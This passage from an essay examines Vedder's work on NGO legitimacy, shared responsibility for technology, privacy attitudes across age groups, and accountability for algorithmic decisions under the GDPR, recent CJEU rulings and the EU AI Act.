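The test is too modest to decide whether the boycott is legitimate, because protecting fish stocks and protecting the livelihood of poor villagers both pass it. Yet Vedder thinks single-issue organisations go wrong in exactly this kind of conflict. An NGO with a good cause could even use the test as an excuse not to ask anyone. Vedder's proposal in a footnote that NGOs open their decision procedures to outsiders looks more useful, because the villagers could then at least find out how the group weighed their income and object.

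*NGO legitimacy* finds that the concept is still unclear in the literature and sorts the theories into four models: market, social change, new institutionalism and critical. A 2024 research note from the European Research Network on Philanthropy (ERNOP) reports a shift towards treating legitimacy as a continuing process instead of a fixed property, and adds that more powerful outsiders often impose the standards. That complicates any list of criteria, including Vedder's. In the fishing case, the group's funders can require an annual report in return for their money, but the villagers have nothing they could withhold to back up their own demands.

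### Responsibility beyond the design stage

The 2009 chapter with Custers shifts the focus from who may act to who has a duty to act, using ultrafast communication as its example. A single optical fibre could carry more than 100 terabits per second, but the electronic nodes that read and forward the data generally handled one gigabit per second, about 100,000 times less. Engineers hoped to remove this bottleneck with nodes that process light without first converting it into electronic signals.

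Vedder and Custers expected faster networks to make sources harder to identify. They also expected the police and intelligence services to collect more data than they could sensibly analyse, with the risk that inaccurate profiles would lead to the arrest of innocent people. They feared that the cost of access and the knowledge it required would exclude some groups, so they wanted offline alternatives for basic needs such as filing a tax return. These concerns depend almost entirely on what companies, governments and users do with the network, rather than on how an optical node works.

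Vedder and Custers oppose the view that people should deal with ethical problems mainly during development, so that engineers can build the solutions into the device. They associate this view with value-sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed to take account of human values when designing technology. Vedder and Custers think that it draws attention away from everyone except the engineers. They also point to a Bush administration plan to limit liability to risks that were foreseeable at the time of design. Under such a rule, a manufacturer would not have to pay for harm that nobody could have predicted before the product was in use.

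Their own account divides the life of a technology into research and development, production, and introduction into society. In each phase they separate the responsibility to identify a problem from the responsibility to respond to it. An engineer may be the first to see that making a device will pollute a river but lack the power to stop it. She should then tell those who can act, such as an environmental NGO. Each party's responsibility depends on its expertise and means. No party can shift all its responsibility to the others, so a weapons manufacturer cannot leave everything to the people who fire the weapons.

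Vedder and Custers understate the case for concentrating on design. Built-in protection reaches every user, including those who never change a setting, and it usually costs less than a later repair. Their own advice on encryption shows how difficult later repair can be. They recommend encrypting wireless traffic in a way that lets the authorities read it when the law permits. Criminals might find the same way in, and neither a regulator nor a consumer organisation can easily remove it once millions of devices contain it, so it should be debated before anyone builds it.

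Exclusion from the network is different, because no engineer can decide what a subscription will cost in ten years or whether the tax office will still accept paper forms. Vedder and Custers are therefore right that ethical scrutiny cannot stop at the design stage, but this is a weaker objection to value-sensitive design than they suggest. Designers can take values seriously during design without claiming to settle every later question.

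Vedder and Custers prefer overlapping responsibilities to gaps in which nobody is responsible. But when responsibilities overlap, each party may wait for another to act. In the phishing case, an e-mail provider could check senders, the bank could stop asking for personal details by e-mail, and the customer could look more closely at the address. If none of them does so, all three are open to criticism because their responsibilities overlap, but this doesn't settle who should bear the loss. Vedder and Custers want all parties to keep talking throughout the process. That would help them spot problems early, though a court or a legislator would still have to decide how to divide the loss.

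### Privacy concerns among young and old

Vedder and the psychologist Wouter Steijn used survey data to test the popular belief that social norms about privacy had changed and people had become comfortable sharing more. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had suggested this in 2010, and the amount that young people disclosed online seemed to support him.

In *Privacy concerns, dead or misunderstood?*, Steijn and Vedder (2015) used a 2012 online survey of 1,002 people in the Netherlands, aged 12 to 83, to compare the attitudes of adolescents, young adults and adults to privacy, freedom and security. Adolescents were less concerned about their privacy than the two older groups were, but all three groups were less concerned about privacy than about freedom or security.

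By the time the article appeared, Vedder had moved to Leuven. According to a biography in a bookseller's listing for *Ethics and the Internet*, he became a full-time professor there in October 2014 and kept a part-time post in Tilburg.

The ranking does not show that people care little about privacy. Vedder had described privacy as serving other values, and people who think of it that way might well rank freedom first. Concern is also an imperfect measure of value, because someone who feels safe may value privacy highly and worry little about it.

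The age difference also cannot show that a new generation has given up privacy. A 15-year-old and a 50-year-old in 2012 differ in both age and year of birth, and a single survey cannot separate the effects of the two. Steijn (2014), in *Developing a sense of privacy*, a Tilburg dissertation that Vedder co-supervised, explores the idea that stage of life explains part of the difference. Adolescents need to make friends and try out identities, and social network sites help them do both. Most adults already have stable relationships and less reason to experiment.

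For the dissertation, Steijn designed a panel study with eight age groups, each split into users and non-users of social network sites. He aimed for at least 100 people in each of the 16 resulting groups, or 1,600 in total. He acknowledges that the results cannot establish that development causes the differences, which would require following the same people as they grow older.

In *Why concern regarding privacy differs*, Steijn, Schouten and Vedder used data from 1,008 Facebook users and 712 non-users to study what people mean by privacy. They found that differing ideas of privacy explained part of the gap in concern between young and old. For example, a teenager who thinks of privacy as keeping secrets from her parents and an adult who thinks of it as control over personal data may answer the same question differently even if they disagree about little.

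## Accountability for algorithms, from 2017

In Leuven, Vedder returned to group profiles with Laurens Naudts, after the EU had adopted the GDPR but before it applied. The GDPR relied heavily on accountability. In *Accountability for the Use of Algorithms in a Big Data Environment* (2017), Vedder and Naudts concluded that the regulation's rules would not be enough for decisions that organisations make with the help of algorithms and very large datasets.

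They define accountability as the ability to explain and justify actions, decisions and policies, with good reasons, to a forum, meaning the person or body to whom an organisation owes the account. The forum may be hypothetical, so a bank should have its reasons ready even if nobody has asked for them. Accountability therefore requires more than openness. A bank that publishes the source code of its lending software has not explained why it turned down a particular customer or shown that it was right to do so.

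### Technical and contextual complexity

Vedder and Naudts describe a problem they call technical complexity. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of a score it bought from a credit agency. She cannot read the agency's code. Even a programmer who can read it may be unable to predict what it will do with millions of records, because some programs use random steps and credit scoring may combine several algorithms. The agency may also have used another company's estimate of her income. Then the bank can describe the last step in the decision, but not the earlier ones that shaped it.

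Contextual complexity arises from how the calculation interacts with society. Values shape the score before the software runs, because somebody has to decide what it should predict and which data to use, but people tend to treat the result as plain fact. The software may also put the woman in a group that nobody had thought of before and that its members would not recognise. The property it assigns to the group is often non-distributive, meaning that it is true of her only as a member. She can hardly dispute it if she doesn't know that the group exists.

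Vedder and Naudts also discuss trade secrets under this heading, but they point out that secrecy is a human decision, not part of how algorithms work. A legislator can therefore order a company to open its files, though the files may still be impossible to understand.

### What the GDPR requires and where it stops

Vedder and Naudts examine four mechanisms in the GDPR:

- records in which the controller lists its purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, and who receives the data
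- an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk, covering its necessity, its proportionality, the risks and the planned safeguards
- the right in Article 22 not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects
- transparency about matters such as the purpose of the processing and, for automated decisions, the "logic involved"

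All four duties depend on personal data. If the agency works with anonymous data, or a company applies a finding to a whole neighbourhood, they may never arise. Vedder and Naudts give the examples of job interviews and local advertisements. The advertisements are the better example, because a profile counts as personal data once an employer applies it to a particular candidate.

Another weakness of the records and assessments is that they concern the future, while accountability usually concerns what has already happened. Large datasets are appealing largely because algorithms find unplanned uses for them, so the bank cannot list every risk beforehand. This objection is fair but a little overstated, since the GDPR also requires a controller to review its assessment when the risk changes.

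Article 22 seems to fit the refused loan best, but it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an employee approves the refusal, the bank can argue that a human made the decision. The article also exempts decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the customer has explicitly agreed to. If the exemption rests on the contract or her consent, she can still ask for human intervention and contest the result, but the employee who reviews it may hesitate to overrule a figure that looks objective. She also has to do most of the work herself, and few people have time to check every automated decision about them.

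The GDPR does not specify how much a company must reveal about the "logic involved". Vedder and Naudts asked whether the phrase meant the mathematical sequence or the substantive argument behind a decision. A bank could state its purpose and list the kinds of data it used without saying which factor counted most.

### The Court's answer on the "logic involved"

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered this question eight years later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the actual profiling had led to the opposite result.

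The CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. The company must give an explanation even if its system is complex. The Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data about her would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

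The ruling also requires a company that invokes a trade secret to give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake, according to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

This is closer to the substantive argument than to the mathematical sequence, but it covers only half of accountability as Vedder and Naudts define it. The woman learns that the length of her residence counted against her, but not why it should count. A company could meet the Court's standard by clearly explaining a decision it made for a bad reason.

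In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court also narrowed the gap left by the word "solely" in Article 22. It ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank can therefore no longer avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely follow the score. Neither ruling helps where there are no personal data, or where an employee actually weighs the score against other evidence.

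### Mary's car and her dog

In his 2018 chapter, Vedder used the example of Mary, who owns an Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier, to show what these rules miss. An insurer that learned of a link between such owners and a fatal disease could charge all of them more. Discrimination law traditionally protects against unequal treatment on grounds such as race, sex or religion, and owning a small dog is not one of them. Vedder expects machine learning to produce a "plethora" of new grounds. He argues that harming people merely because they belong to a category comes very close to discrimination, and that it may also violate their individuality if they don't know about the characteristic that puts them in the category or have it only through circumstance.

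He and Naudts had already proposed looking for "unfair differentiation", meaning unjustified unequal treatment, whether or not it rests on a ground listed in law. They added that algorithms might increase fair differentiation too. European law is somewhat more open to unlisted grounds than their account suggests, since the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" sex or race. But the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states applying EU law, so it would give Mary only limited help against a private insurer.

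The harder problem is that Vedder and Naudts offer no test for telling fair differentiation from unfair. Naudts suggested one in a 2017 conference paper that Vedder cites. It uses luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unfair when they result from bad luck and not from people's own choices. Mary is a difficult case for this test because she chose the car and the dog but could not have known that together they would raise her premium. The test works better for a characteristic she could not have changed, such as a childhood illness.

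Vedder also imagines that Mary, who has taken an interest in epidemiology, reads about the discovery in her favourite journal. She looks at the dog, then at her car, and trembles. Since the rise of predictive medical tests in the 1980s, many countries have given patients a right not to know about unintended results. Vedder asks whether people need similar protection against data mining or whether such news is "mere collateral damage", and leaves the question open.

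A general right of this kind would be hard to apply. A doctor can ask a patient before a test what she wants to be told, but the journal's editors do not know that Mary exists. If they withheld the article, they would also keep it from readers who want the information. The right makes more sense against an organisation that contacts Mary personally, such as an insurer that sends her a health warning, because it could ask her first.

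### Who should receive the account

Mary's case also raises the question of who the forum should be. Under the GDPR, the forum is mainly the person whose data an organisation processes and the data protection authority. Vedder and Naudts object that algorithms affect more interests than data protection. A low credit score may also reduce someone's opportunities in life, and an authority that is responsible for a single value may overlook this.

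Vedder and Naudts start their proposals with the organisation using an algorithm, which should assess whether that use is desirable in its wider context as well as whether it protects personal data. Engineers, ethicists, companies and NGOs should share what they know. Regulators should monitor industries that rely heavily on algorithms, identify areas where risks have become concrete, and perhaps set up an authority for each. Codes of conduct for particular sectors could help, though Vedder and Naudts regret that the GDPR mentions consulting stakeholders about such codes only in its preamble.

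A year later, Vedder called for "broadly composed" authorities. Their members would include representatives of companies, NGOs and other stakeholders, as well as ethicists and lawyers, who could help put possible moral and legal problems into words. Organisations would report to data authorities even when they process no personal data.

Such an authority might be slow. A banker, a consumer advocate and a philosopher could spend months on whether Mary's premium is unfair, especially without an agreed test, while the insurer went on charging it. The authority's mandate would also be unclear. The insurer could reasonably ask what entitles an ethicist or an NGO to judge its prices, much the same question Vedder asked about NGOs in 2007. He and Naudts concede in a footnote that bodies with conflicting interests may refuse to cooperate, and that any cooperation would have to comply with competition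 law. In the same footnote, they mention Pierre Bellanger's more centralised alternative, a single data agency that would have to authorise any collection or processing of personal data.

The objection is weaker if the authority only investigates and advises, leaving decisions to regulators and courts. This would suit Vedder's wish for a regime that "in the first place enables deliberations", but the advice would matter only if someone acted on it. Authorities for separate sectors would have clearer mandates and could probably work faster. But the problem of the credit score would return, because a banking supervisor has no reason to follow the score's effects on the job market.

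### The AI Act as a test

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, takes the sectoral approach. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, education, law enforcement, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The act could therefore cover the insurer's treatment of Mary without any link to a traditional ground for discrimination.

Article 27 requires some organisations to assess the effects of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before they use it. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, which people and groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how humans will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. This assessment is wider than a data protection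 assessment, and the explicit mention of groups is an improvement for people in Mary's position. But an ordinary private employer that uses AI to select job applicants does not have to do one, even though recruitment is on the high-risk list.

The act's preamble suggests that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups and independent experts in these assessments. This gives stakeholder involvement about the same standing that Vedder and Naudts found it had in the GDPR. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets organisations reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment. This avoids duplicate work, but it may encourage them to treat the wider assessment as an appendix to the data protection one.

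The right to explanation goes further than the GDPR in one respect. Under *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, someone can ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision about them and what the main elements of that decision were, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can apply even when a human made the decision. The preamble, which Springlex reproduces, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so a score that an employee barely considered may not be enough. The right does not depend on personal data, but it does require a decision about a particular person, so it does not cover people who never receive an offer because an algorithm left out their street.

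Article 86 is also limited to cases where other EU law does not already provide the same right. In most credit cases, the GDPR and the Court's 2025 ruling will therefore take precedence. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC considers that the GDPR's definition of the right also applies to the AI Act.

Most of this has little practical effect yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out the new dates, which leave the main duties as follows in December 2026:

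| Duty or right | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on the original list of prohibited practices; measures to support staff's knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties, for example on deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Ban on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
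| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | 2 December 2027 |

The right to explanation formally applies already, but only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply until December 2027. According to slides on the original proposal published by the Council of the European Union, no AI system counts as high-risk until then; on that reading, nobody can use the right yet. Systems already on the market or in service by December 2027 will also remain outside the act unless their design changes significantly, although providers and public authorities must make systems intended for public authorities comply by August 2030. An insurer that introduces its pricing system in time could therefore avoid both the assessment and the explanation for years.

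The act relies on market surveillance authorities rather than a broadly composed authority. Under the 2026 regulation, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask these authorities for documents. Each body has a clear mandate, but none has the task of deciding whether a new kind of differentiation is unfair. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that several member states had still not appointed the necessary authorities in the summer of 2026, about a year after the deadline. Narrow mandates did not prevent this delay, though Vedder's broader body might well have taken longer.

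### Equality, food safety and health data

Vedder and Naudts continued their work on unequal treatment in a 19-page Dutch text, *Kunstmatige Intelligentie en het gelijkheidsbeginsel* ("Artificial intelligence and the principle of equality", 2020). Two articles from 2023, also listed on researchportal.be, return to questions from the work on algorithms and consent.

Vedder and Salvatore Sapienza propose the P-SAFETY model for machine learning in food safety. The model adapts general principles for AI (safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and transparency) to the assessment of food risks, and adds privacy as an overarching principle. Vedder had touched on the subject in 2017, when he and Naudts wrote that algorithms can affect people significantly even if they only process data about things such as seeds and foods. For example, a program that predicts contamination in grain may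 need no personal data, but a wrong prediction could make people ill or cause a farmer to lose the harvest.

In the other, Vedder and Daniela Spajic ask whether patients could have a moral duty to share their health data for better care and research, and whether the law would prevent such a duty. They find that some ethical views do not require consent, although it is important in data protection law. This complements Vedder's argument from the 1990s that people who share their data may expose others to profiling. If sharing can also help other patients, refusing deprives them of that help. But a duty to share would make it more important to control what insurers and employers do with the results, since patients would be less free to protect themselves by refusing.

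No later publication by Vedder was found, nor any public statement by him since 2023 on the AI Act, generative AI or risks from advanced AI. Newer work may exist, because the list on researchportal.be was archived in April 2024 and ended in 2023.
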